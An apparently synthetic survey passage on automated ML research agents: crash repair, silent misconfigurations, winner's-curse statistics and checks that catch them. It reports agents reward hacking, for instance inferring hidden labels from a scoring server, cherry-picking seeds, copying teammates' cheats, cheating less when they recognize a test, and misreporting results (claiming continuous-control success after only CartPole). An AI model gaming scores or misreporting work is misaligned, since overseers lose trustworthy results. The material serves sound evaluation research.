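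*Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (2019) describes a Microsoft cluster whose scheduler retried jobs automatically. The researchers built a program that searched the logs for the cause of each failure. This is difficult because one fault can set off several error messages, and the most obvious message may describe only a consequence of the fault.

Language models can now diagnose why a run crashed and change the code. A typical system gives the model the error log, asks for the smallest change that would fix the problem, and puts the job back in the queue. In the campaign described in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026), 52 of 64 such fixes worked the first time. AlphaLab allows two repairs per experiment and does them before starting new experiments, because the failed run has already used GPU time.

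If a share *c* of runs complete without help, each repair works with probability *r*, and the system allows *k* repairs, then

completion rate = 1 − (1 − c) × (1 − r)^k

If 60% of runs complete without repair and half of all repair attempts work, allowing up to two attempts per run raises the completion rate to 90%. A third attempt would add at most five percentage points, and probably fewer, because the errors that remain tend to be the hardest. In CodeScientist, almost a third of attempts still had errors after 25 rounds of debugging. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) found that models without special training for research often repeated edits that didn't help until they reached their limit. Trained models mostly escaped these loops, and their most common failure was submitting results in the wrong format.

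### Small mistakes in unattended runs

Automatic repair helps only once the system notices a failure. *AGON* (Sun, Ren et al., 2026) describes a system in which one agent plans experiments, another writes and runs the code, and a third checks the work. The system has carried out thousands of these rounds in more than ten fields. One recurring failure is what the paper calls checking too late. The system submits a job that should take five hours and sets an alarm for when it should finish. If the code crashes after five seconds, the system doesn't find out until the alarm goes off.

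If a crashed job keeps eight GPUs reserved for five hours before the agent checks it, it wastes 40 GPU-hours. If the faulty line is in code that 20 such jobs share in parallel, they waste 800 GPU-hours. A person would normally check after a few minutes, because new code tends to fail early. Sun and colleagues think a single change to the agent's instructions can fix this problem.

Other mistakes need more human help. Agon ran one training program on a CPU for hours although a GPU server was available. After repeated failures, it also sometimes stopped and waited for a human decision it didn't need, which once wasted a night of computing time.

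A case study that Agon itself wrote about a robotics project shows how much such errors can cost. During the first 22 rounds, before the project had a checking agent, the system spent $579 on four servers and started 69 evaluations. Nineteen gave valid results above zero. Another 19 reported a success rate of zero, and no agent investigated why. The system therefore spent about $8 per evaluation started, but $30 per valid result above zero. A zero can mean that the robot's control program is bad or that the test software is broken, and the two look the same in a table of results. Later in the project, one important comparison failed 13 times on two servers before it produced valid data.

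A system can also waste compute on the same error many times if its agents don't share what they learn. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (Au, Acherjee and colleagues, 2026) studied two tree-search agents, AIDE and ML-Master, on nine data-science competitions. When a version of the code crashed, only the version written to fix it received the error message. Other branches then hit the same bug, often dozens of times in one search.

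Au and colleagues added a shared list of errors and fixes. The system shortens each error message, records which repairs failed and which worked, and adds the list to the instructions for all later versions. One entry warns against an outdated option in a popular library and gives its replacement. With AIDE, the share of errors that repeated earlier ones fell from 46% to 7.8%, and the share of versions that ran without errors rose from 54.7% to 79.0%. The number of runs with a gold-medal score rose from 22 to 38 out of 90. All the tests used GPT-5-mini, a small model, and a stronger model might repeat fewer errors even without the list.

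When more than 40% of recent experiments have failed, AlphaLab has a supervisor agent read the logs for common causes and correct the notes that all the other agents use. Because the notes are shared, a wrong correction can spread to every agent. In *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026), agents can propose repairs to the software that runs the experiments, but each change has to pass the normal code review and tests first.

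A repair can also change the experiment. When a training run in Agon took too long, the coding agent sometimes assumed that the method was slow, when the cause was actually a bug. It then switched to a simpler method without telling the planning agent, so the run produced a score for a different experiment from the one planned.

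## Runs that finish but test the wrong thing

In a silent misconfiguration, the code ignores or changes a setting without an error message. As with Agon's unannounced switch to a simpler method, the score then comes from an experiment other than the one intended, and the results table does not show this.

A run that finishes but tests the wrong thing usually does far more harm than a crash. Suppose an agent plans a five-hour run on eight GPUs to test a new loss. If the code crashes after a minute, the run uses about 0.13 GPU-hours, and it is clear that the loss is still untested. If the code ignores the new setting and trains with the old loss, the run uses all 40 GPU-hours and scores about the same as the baseline. The agent then records that the new loss doesn't help and may skip related ideas. If the fault is in code that all experiments share, it also affects every later run until someone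 finds it, and each wrong score enters the history that the search policy uses to pick its next experiment.

The training loss often looks normal even when a run is flawed. According to *TTrace* (2025), which presents a tool for checking training on many GPUs, a program with a silent bug can show much the same loss and gradient patterns as a correct one. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Plumbline* that a falling loss only shows that the model is fitting the data it receives, which may be wrong. They cite a study of 1,000 fixed bugs in four deep-learning frameworks, in which 24.3% of the bugs produced wrong results without a crash.

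### Li's 10,469 experiments

A campaign from early 2026 shows how far such faults can spread. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, Xiaoyi Li describes how two agents, one using Claude Opus and the other Gemini 2.5 Pro, spent 27 days looking for a model that recognizes collisions in dashcam videos. They had 1,500 videos, half of which showed a collision or near miss. The score was average precision, which measures how well a model ranks these above the rest. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one about 0.5 on these data.

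All the models had the same basic structure. A ready-made network, the backbone, turned each video frame into a list of numbers. An encoder combined information across frames, and a pooling step merged the frames into one summary for the final prediction. The experiments trained only the parts after the backbone, so a run took about 3–10 minutes on one GPU. The agents could choose from six backbones, five encoders, four kinds of pooling, three losses and various training settings. This gave 108,000 combinations, not counting continuous settings such as the learning rate.

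In each of 1,683 cycles, an agent read the results so far and proposed three to five configurations. A separate program added variants of the promising ones. Of the 42,042 configurations they produced, 10,469 (25%) ran to completion. The system dropped the rest as near-duplicates or gave them too low a priority to run.

The two servers had 16 H100 GPUs, so the campaign had

16 × 27 × 24 = 10,368 GPU-hours

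available. Training used 3,227 of them, or 31%. Li attributes the low figure to gaps in scheduling, the work of extracting features from the videos, and evaluation. The comparable share in Zhou and colleagues' campaign was about 75%. At their rate of $3.49 per GPU-hour, the training would cost about $11,300 and all the available hours about $36,200. The agents' own model use cost about $2,000.

### The four faults

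Between 25 and 27 February, about two and a half weeks into the campaign, people found and fixed four faults:

| Fault | Fixed on | Best score after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluation used the wrong data split | 25 February | not reported (0.8478 before) |
| The code ignored the loss setting | 26 February | 0.8851 |
| The code ignored the pooling setting | 27 February | 0.8962 |
| The evaluation ran the model differently from training | 27 February | 0.9245 |

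The wrong data split affected 8,730 experiments. The evaluation loaded an incorrect list of which videos belonged to which split, so it scored the models on a contaminated test set. This kind of leakage usually makes scores too high, because a model can do well on videos it has already seen. The score of 0.8478 is therefore not strictly comparable with the later ones.

The ignored loss setting meant that the agents could not really test focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the model already classifies well. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, focal loss multiplies the ordinary loss by

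(1 − p)^γ

With γ = 3, this factor is 0.001 for an easy example with p = 0.9 and 0.125 for a harder one with p = 0.5. The agents could choose the type of loss and the value of γ, but neither choice had any effect. The setting turned out to matter in the final results, where the best run with focal loss scored 0.9245 and the best run with the standard loss scored 0.8763.

The code also ignored the pooling setting. The agents selected attention pooling, which learns how much weight to give each frame, but the code always took a plain average. A collision may fill only a few frames, which an average can dilute. While the code ignored both the loss and pooling settings, all 12 combinations of three losses and four kinds of pooling ran the same experiment. The search space appeared to have 108,000 combinations, but only 9,000 were different.

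The last fault concerned padding, the empty frames that bring short clips up to a common length. The evaluation treated padded clips differently than training did, so it measured the models under conditions they hadn't trained for. After the fix, the best score rose by 0.028, although new experiments may have contributed.

Li estimates that silent misconfigurations affected about 8,975 experiments, or 86% of the total. If these used an average amount of compute, they account for about 2,800 GPU-hours. Some of these runs were still useful. The agents first tried V-JEPA 2, a backbone trained on video, on 17 February, when all four faults were present, and it was still the best backbone after the fixes. A large difference can remain visible when a fault affects every run in the same way. But the early runs provided no information about losses or pooling.

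### Why the agents missed them

In each cycle, the agents saw the 20 best configurations with their scores, a summary of recent choices, the logs of the last ten failed experiments and the rules for new proposals. None of this showed what the code did with a setting. A language model could also edit the code, but only to repair crashes, which these faults never caused.

When code ignores a setting, changing that setting leaves the score the same apart from random variation. An agent that sees only the scores can't distinguish this from a real finding that the setting doesn't matter. A wrong data split or a faulty evaluation is even harder to spot, because it changes every score and leaves no correct result for comparison. An agent that could read the training code and run small tests on it might have found the faults, so the failure doesn't show that agents can't find them.

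Agents can notice a wrong score if it is implausible enough. In one of *AlphaLab*'s language-model campaigns, the leaderboard mixed scores from full training runs with scores from quick tests of whether the code worked. The quick tests gave about 8 bits per byte, the score of a model that treats all 256 possible bytes as equally likely (log₂ 256 = 8). Properly trained models scored around 1. The planning agent noticed the difference and warned the other agents in their shared notes.

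A smaller model, GPT-5.1-mini, failed at the same task because it couldn't convert its loss to bits per byte. The conversion takes one line:

bits per byte = loss per token / (ln 2 × bytes per token)

One system ran 33 experiments, all of which produced unusable scores, ranging from zero to infinity. It found the cause only after using up its budget.

Automated systems can also keep results that are implausibly good. In a campaign on forecasting electricity use, several models had suspiciously small errors, probably because of data leakage. Automated reports flagged these results, but the system didn't exclude them.

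*AlphaLab* had more success with a critic agent that reads the evaluation code before any experiments start. In a currency-forecasting campaign, the critic found a calculation that used the current day's closing price, which nobody would know at the time of the forecast. In another campaign, it found that a test of GPU programs had its inputs reversed and accepted results far too easily.

### Do Li's conclusions hold up?

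Li concludes that the agents searched better than chance and made real discoveries about model design. For the comparison with random search, Li counted only experiments after the last fix and recorded the best score so far:

| Search | After 50 runs | After 100 runs | After 500 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 0.9852 | 0.9852 | 0.9901 |
| Random search with new configurations | 0.9648 | 0.9751 | not tested |
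| The agents' configurations in random order | 0.9876 | 0.9897 | 0.9944 |

The agents led random search by 0.020 after 50 runs and by 0.010 after 100. But they had already learned from thousands of earlier experiments that V-JEPA 2 was the best backbone, while random search would have picked it only about one time in six. The comparison therefore can't show that the agents would beat random search from the same starting point.

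In the last row, the best score rises sooner because shuffling the agents' configurations moves some of the good ones from late in the search to the beginning. This doesn't mean that random order beats the agents, and Li also warns against reading the row that way.

Most of the campaign's improvement came from the bug fixes, as Li acknowledges. The best score rose by 0.077 during the three days of fixes. Afterwards, the agents gained only about 0.005 between their 50th and 500th runs.

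The scores are inconsistent. Li gives 0.9245 as the best result of the whole campaign, but in the comparison above, the agents passed 0.98 within 50 runs, and even random search reached 0.96. The two sets of scores may come from different data or versions of the evaluation, but Li doesn't explain the difference.

The other main claim is that architecture, meaning the choice of backbone and encoder, explains 94% of the differences in score. This figure comes from an analysis of variance, which calculates

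η² = variation between architectures / total variation

Across 838 experiments after the fixes, η² was 0.94. But η² depends heavily on the size of each group, and the agents had tried some architectures much more often than others. When Li took ten experiments from each of 11 architectures, η² fell to 0.50. Chance alone would give an average of 0.09 with such groups, so architecture does matter, but much less than it appeared to across all 838 experiments.

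Nearly all of the effect comes from the backbone. Among experiments with V-JEPA 2, the choice of encoder explained only 3.5% of the variation. The main discovery was therefore that a backbone trained on video worked better for this video task than those trained on images. This may not hold for similar tasks, because an image backbone, SigLIP 2, came first on a second set of collision videos, though Li tested only 31 configurations there.

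The experiment counts don't add up either. Li reports 8,730 experiments with the wrong data split and 3,003 after the last fix. These add up to 11,733, which is 1,264 more than the campaign's total. Some experiments may appear in both groups because the system scored them again, but the published account doesn't mention this. Only 1,337 experiments have complete records of their settings, which makes it hard for anyone else to check.

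Li also develops Orze, the software that ran the campaign. The basic version is free, but the version with autonomous research agents requires a commercial licence, so Li has an interest in showing that such agents search well. The description of the four faults makes the system look worse, so this interest gives less reason to doubt it.

### Reproductions that changed the method

Li's agents proposed valid experiments that the code didn't carry out. Agents that write their own code can also depart from the plan. *Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, August 2026) audits 30 attempts to reproduce well-known machine-learning methods. The paper's system, ABE-Ralph, gives an agent a contract that lists the required data, components, comparisons and measures. After the run, ABE-Ralph compares the results and code with the contract.

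The system reached what Yu and colleagues call a 93% robust execution rate, but only 13 of the 30 attempts passed every check. The other 17 departed from the original method in at least one way, and many did so in several:

| Departure | Attempts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete experiment | 16 | an image generator completed 4 of its 12 planned tests |
| Protocol changed without notice | 6 | a summarization model started from random parameters instead of the published ones |
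| Central part or comparison missing | 5 | the agent never ran the baseline it was supposed to beat |
| Conclusion reversed at small scale | 4 | a cut-down network did better than the full version |
| Results saved under unexpected names | 2 | a file said "acc" instead of "accuracy" |

Some of the six unannounced changes made the experiment smaller. An agent trained a vision transformer, a type of image-recognition model, on a small dataset without the large-scale training that normally comes first. This lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points, and an older type of network beat the transformer, reversing the original paper's conclusion. Other changes affected the method itself. An agent trained a search model without the difficult wrong answers it is meant to learn from, so the model couldn't separate relevant passages from irrelevant ones.

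The most misleading case involved a reinforcement-learning method for controlling simulated robots. All nine robot experiments crashed. The agent ran the method successfully only on CartPole, a much simpler pole-balancing task, but its report claimed success at continuous control.

The count of 17 is only a rough measure of how often agents take shortcuts. The one contract that Yu and colleagues print in full allows 18 GPU-hours on a laptop GPU with 8 GB of memory, and permits smaller batches and less training. If the other budgets were similar, many of the incomplete experiments are unsurprising, and they are a problem only when the report does not disclose what is missing. The software assigns categories partly by searching for phrases such as "from scratch", which can also appear in a faithful reproduction. One attempt counts as a departure because its training was unstable, but it may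 have been an honest failure to reproduce the result.

The agents made these changes even though they had a written contract. One of its rules addresses repairs that change the experiment. If the GPU runs out of memory, the agent may process fewer images at a time, but it may not shrink them from 256 × 256 pixels to 64 × 64.

### Tests that catch silent faults

A few short tests at the start would probably have caught all four of Li's faults:

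| Fault | Tests that could catch it |
|---|---|
| Wrong data split | look for videos that are in both training and test data; shuffle the labels |
| Ignored loss setting | change the loss and compare the output; list unused settings |
| Ignored pooling setting | change the pooling and compare the output; list unused settings |
| Evaluation that differs from training | score the same clips with both programs; reproduce a known result |

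The simplest way to check that the code uses a setting is to change only that setting and confirm that the output changes. For example, the agent can train a model twice with the same random seed, once with average pooling and once with attention pooling. If the two runs produce identical numbers, the code isn't using the setting. Without a fixed seed, random variation could make an unused setting appear to work. One training step is enough to test many settings, but some, such as a learning-rate schedule, may have no effect until later.

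Li's agents could adjust 15 settings. One standard run and 15 runs that each changed one setting would have taken less than three GPU-hours, even at ten minutes each. The misconfigured experiments used roughly a thousand times as much GPU time.

A different output doesn't prove that a setting works correctly, however. Wen and colleagues therefore compare the output with a trusted reference. Their system, which Amazon uses in production, changes one setting in a standard training recipe, runs a single training step, and compares the gradients with those from a separate implementation of the same model. For each part of the model, it calculates the relative difference

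s = ‖g − g(reference)‖ / ‖g(reference)‖

where g is the gradient. Small differences are normal, because computers round numbers and GPU calculations can vary slightly between runs. The system measures both effects and reports a fault only if

s > 4 × max(F(run), F(precision))

F(run) is the difference between two identical runs, and F(precision) is the difference caused by rounding. If these are 0.2% and 0.5%, the limit is 2%, so a difference of 1.5% passes and one of 30% fails.

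Other checks in the system are designed to expose hidden faults. Before loading a model's parameters, the system fills every position with an invalid number, so any parameter that the loading step skips is easy to spot. It also trains the model for one step with a learning rate of zero and saves it. The saved parameters should exactly match the originals, and any difference points to a fault in saving or conversion.

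In September and October 2026, the system found 61 problems in 13 combinations of training software and language model, and 32 of them were silent. A coding agent chooses which checks to run but can't change the rules for passing them, and a human reviewer confirms each problem. The comparison misses faults in code that the training software and the reference share, because their results will agree.

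Tests of the model alone are faster but miss most real faults. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) presents a tool that runs up to 18 checks on a single batch of data, each typically taking about a second. One check replaces an example in the batch with a copy of another and tests whether the predictions for the remaining examples stay the same. It found a bug in a published image model, whose predictions for one image depended on the others in the batch. Another check tests whether the loss before training is close to ln C, the expected value for C equally likely classes (about 0.69 for two classes).

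Gwardys inserted artificial bugs into 191 models of types that weren't used to develop the tool. The tool detected 78% of the bugs, compared with 48% for a program that monitors training. But only three of 28 real bugs from Stack Overflow, a programming forum, and three of 18 real silent training errors were of a kind that such a tool could detect. Most of the others were outside the model, for example in the training software. The tool would probably have missed Li's pooling fault too, because a model with average pooling works normally, even though it isn't the model the agent asked for.

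Reproducing a known result tests the whole process, including the evaluation. Yu and colleagues print a contract that sets an expected score of 0.78 for a search method, with an acceptable range of 0.73 to 0.80. A score well outside the range suggests a fault in the data, training or evaluation. Repeating the test during a campaign can also catch faults from later code changes. But the test won't reveal that a setting is being ignored if the known result doesn't depend on that setting. It also requires a trustworthy published score for the same data.

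Shuffling the labels is a test for leakage. The agent randomly reassigns the labels "collision" and "no collision" among all the videos before splitting the data, then trains and evaluates as usual. The labels no longer have anything to do with the videos, so a model can do no better than chance on videos it hasn't seen. If 20% of the test videos are also in the training data and the model memorizes their labels, its expected accuracy is

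0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60%

instead of 50%. The shuffling has to cover both the training and the test labels. If the test videos kept their true labels, memorizing the wrong ones wouldn't raise the score, and the leak could go unnoticed. A small overlap may also be hard to distinguish from luck when there are only one or two hundred test videos, so it makes sense to compare the lists of videos directly as well.

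Finally, a program can record the settings it used, not just the ones the agent requested. ALF, a library for reinforcement learning, has a function that lists every setting in the configuration that the program didn't use, including those the code overrode. Such a list could have exposed both of Li's ignored settings, unless the code read them and then did nothing with them. T5X, a library for training language models, stops with an error by default if the configuration contains a setting it doesn't recognize, so a misspelled name causes an immediate crash instead of a full run with the wrong value.

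## Scores that rise without a better method

An experiment can run exactly as planned and still produce a gain that isn't real. The system may have selected a result that scored well by chance, the agent may have found a way to raise the score without improving the method, or the method may work only on the model and data used in the search. Tests for silent faults won't catch these problems, because every setting works as intended.

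### The luck of the best score

Suppose a system tests 1,000 methods that are all exactly as good as the baseline. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 points affects each score, so about two-thirds of the scores fall within 0.5 points of the true value. The system keeps the method with the highest score. If the noise follows a bell curve, the winner's expected lead over the baseline's true performance is

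expected lead = σ × κ(N)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and κ(N) is the average value of the largest of N draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. For 1,000 methods, κ is 3.24, so the winner looks about 1.6 points better although it is no better at all.

| Equal methods tested | κ(N) | Expected lead with noise of 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
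| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 |

If the methods do differ, part of the winner's lead over the average method is real. When the true differences also follow a bell curve, with standard deviation s, the real share is

real share = s² / (s² + σ²)

If s is 0.5 points, the best of 1,000 methods leads the average by about 2.3 points, and half of that lead is real. If s is only 0.1 points, the leaderboard would look much the same, with the best method ahead by about 1.7 points, but less than 0.1 points of that lead is real.

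### Repeated seeds, fresh data and a final confirmation

The average of k runs with different seeds has noise of σ/√k. Four runs per method would therefore halve the false lead in the first example to 0.8 points, but would use four times the compute. Repeating only the leading methods uses less. If the system reruns the top ten with four new seeds each and ignores their old scores, it needs just 40 extra runs, and the false lead falls to about 0.4 points.

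The team can remove the remaining bias by picking one winner, running it and the baseline again with new seeds, and reporting only the new scores. Nobody chooses between methods at this stage, so luck is as likely to lower the result as to raise it. The difference between the two scores still has noise of about 0.35 points with four runs each, and about 0.18 with 16 runs each. METR's repeat runs of the speedrun improvements served the same purpose.

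New seeds don't help if the luck lies in the test questions. For an accuracy of p on n questions, this noise is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

At 50% accuracy, the standard error of the score is 0.5 percentage points with 10,000 questions and 5 points with 100. A method that happens to suit the validation questions will score well on them in every repeat run, so confirming an improvement also requires test data that the search has never used.

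Some systems check for luck during the search. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a rule that accepts an improvement at once if it exceeds twice the measured noise. The system accepts a smaller improvement only if a run with a second seed also beats the current best. All its agents build on that best version, so a version accepted by luck would distort every later comparison. In a long search, some lucky results will still pass. Even if the current best has an accurate score, about 23 of 1,000 equally good methods would exceed the twice-the-noise threshold by chance.

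The program written for an idea can also score well by luck. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared programs selected by a search with new programs for the same ideas on 31 classification tasks. The selected programs scored about 0.4 points higher, though in one version of the analysis, removing a single task almost eliminated the difference. The researchers also estimate that writing a new program is a better use of compute than rerunning the old one with another seed, unless writing it takes about 10 to 13 times as much compute as training.

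### How much luck affects real searches

The effect is largest when there is little validation data. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured it with AUC, a score for how well a model separates two classes (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Reporting the best of 10 seeds raised AUC by 0.016 on average, and the best of 100 raised it by 0.026. The second figure is about 1.6 times the first, as the values of κ predict. With 5,000 examples, the effect had nearly disappeared.

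Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a version if it scored better. After the first rewrite, only 4–39% of the new versions were real improvements. The final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on new questions with 16 validation questions, and 1 to 5 points higher with 256. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused questions removed the bias on average, but a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. Stricter rules for accepting a change didn't improve the final results, so in these experiments the unused questions mainly made the reported gain more accurate.

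This happens much less in searches with more data. In Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Claude agents developed models on eight datasets, most with at least 5,000 validation examples. A second agent then tried to rebuild each model from a description of 32 or 64 tokens, without seeing the validation data or the first agent's code. It largely matched the original performance, which it couldn't have done if the gains had depended on quirks of the validation set. The agents also did as well or better when the only feedback was whether a model had beaten the previous best, which reveals very little about the validation data. With 5,000 examples and 50 attempts, Bertran and colleagues can guarantee with 95% confidence that the measured accuracy of the seventh improvement is within 4.7 percentage points of its true accuracy.

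The same agents behaved differently when they could access the validation data directly and were told to maximize the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on held-out data. Ordinary search with plenty of validation data therefore seems fairly safe, but less so when an agent pursues the score itself.

### Anthropic's weak-to-strong researcher

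In reward hacking, the agent itself inflates the score, whereas the leaked test videos in Li's campaign were an accident. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic study from April 2026, shows how much agents can achieve with a numerical target and how readily they game it. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the problem of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. This problem stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

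The weak teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong student 4 billion. The main task was to judge which of two chat answers was better. The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with correct labels, a student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap.

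In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked a total of 800 hours over five days and reached 0.97. Each agent had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague starting direction, and the agents shared findings and code through a forum. Without separate directions, they soon settled on similar ideas but still reached almost three times the human score.

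Compute and model use cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. This doesn't include the researchers' work on the tests. The agents also started with the team's versions of the published methods, so they didn't have to repeat the two researchers' work.

The agents could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked. The team had removed all the correct labels from their workspaces and had tried to remove patterns that would give answers away. The agents found several ways around these precautions:

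- They used accidental patterns in the data that pointed to the right answer.
- They tried many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and built on it.
- They worked out some hidden labels from the scores that the server returned.
- On a coding task, they found the answers without using either the teacher or the student.

None of the researchers had predicted these hacks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified the entries that used them. But unlimited submissions had effectively turned the test set into a validation set, so part of the 0.97 may still be due to luck.

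### Why limits on submissions helped little

Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that limiting submissions stopped the hacks only when the limit was extremely tight, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. With any limit loose enough for normal research, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and used the same hacks again.

Limiting the number of scored attempts only partly reduces the false gain from picking the luckiest seed. Cutting attempts from 1,000 to 100 lowers κ from 3.24 to 2.51, which leaves more than three-quarters of the gain. Even with ten attempts, almost half remains. Hacks that use patterns in the data may need no submissions at all. A limit also reduces the feedback available to legitimate experiments, so the team recommends testing the discovered methods on entirely new datasets instead.

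Agents that share a forum can also copy each other's cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down.

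Cheating also carried over to new problems. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of the others. A research system that records failures for agents to learn from should therefore probably remove the details of any cheat it catches.

### How often current models cheat

Cheating varies widely between models. In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security company, published results for 20 models in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports some of the figures:

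| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences mean little, because each scenario had only five repeats. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

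These rates may not apply to research, where an agent works on one score for days. Even a low rate can matter there, because a search policy selects for high scores and cheating produces them. At 0.8%, about eight runs in a campaign of 1,000 would involve cheating, and some of those could end up at the top of the leaderboard.

Models may also cheat less when they recognize a test. In a quick experiment for peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in an environment designed to tempt it. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt mentioned that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the older Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one environment, but it suggests that published cheating rates could be too low for the newest models. Models also cheat in tests that aren't designed to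 provoke it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

### From small models to a production model

A method that genuinely improves results on one task may fail on another. Wen, Qiu and colleagues took two methods that their agents had discovered on chat data and applied them to checking mathematics and code. They allowed new hyperparameters but no changes to the methods. The better one reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse. It relied on the student's own first guesses, which were much weaker for code.

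The team also tried a discovered method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates which of the weak teacher's labels are correct by combining them with the strong model's own preferences. The best of several configurations improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise, and luck in picking the best one may have raised even that small gain.

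Wen, Qiu and colleagues blame the failure on the large model's preferences, which gave too weak a signal to correct the labels. They had tried only one simple way of asking for those preferences, and they suspect that a better one might have worked. Anthropic's summary calls the tested method the agents' most effective, but the method described in the full account had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task, well below the record of 0.97. The trial therefore shows that one good method failed to transfer at the first attempt, but it remains unknown whether the best one would have transferred.

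### Ten alignment failures

Anthropic's next study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), had a much stronger evaluator. Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train ten kinds of unwanted behaviour out of small open models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth) and obeying harmful instructions hidden in data. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, and each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

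The agents optimized three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had closed:

share closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

It then took the geometric mean, which multiplies n shares together and takes the nth root. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another gets 30%, whereas an ordinary average would give 50%. A method that doesn't improve the score on one of the benchmarks gets zero overall.

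The evaluator also rejected methods that significantly harmed the model's general abilities. The agents never saw the test questions, and another copy of Opus 4.8 had to approve the code before each run. A further benchmark stayed completely hidden from the agents.

The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap. For all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, though none of these had more than about 14 billion parameters. The cleanest evidence comes from Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, because Chen and colleagues didn't use Petri scores to select methods. They did use the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods. The selected methods did better than the untrained models in almost every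 Petri test.

The precautions did not stop all cheating. A monitor that read the agents' work afterwards confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result. The monitor relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, so it could miss cheating by a model that hides its intentions better.

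The study also compared the agents with 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop a method and contributed 30 ideas for seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, in an average of 6.4 hours. Using the human ideas as starting points for new searches didn't improve the agents' results.

This comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers couldn't test an idea and revise it, while each team of agents could learn from roughly 150 scored methods. The agents' result is also the best of those scores, so it is inflated by luck. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several searches, compared with 20% for the average human proposal. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

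Chen and colleagues also tested the approach on a production-scale model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for it. The best of more than 50 attempts closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. In April, the team had moved a finished method from small models to a large one. This time the agent searched on the large model itself, which avoids the need to transfer a method but takes more compute per experiment. The agent also optimized the same Petri score used to measure its success, so this result is less reliable than those on the small models.

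### Is evaluation now the hard part?

Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude that automated research is already practical when a program can score the outcome. They also think the main difficulty in alignment research is shifting from finding ideas to designing evaluations. The August study supports both claims.

The case for practicality is fairly strong. The agents' methods worked on benchmarks, simulated conversations and larger models that weren't used in the search. The agents' model use cost roughly $4 an hour, while Anthropic paid its human researchers $150 an hour. Even if luck inflated the leaderboard scores, it can't easily explain gains on the hidden benchmark for all ten problems.

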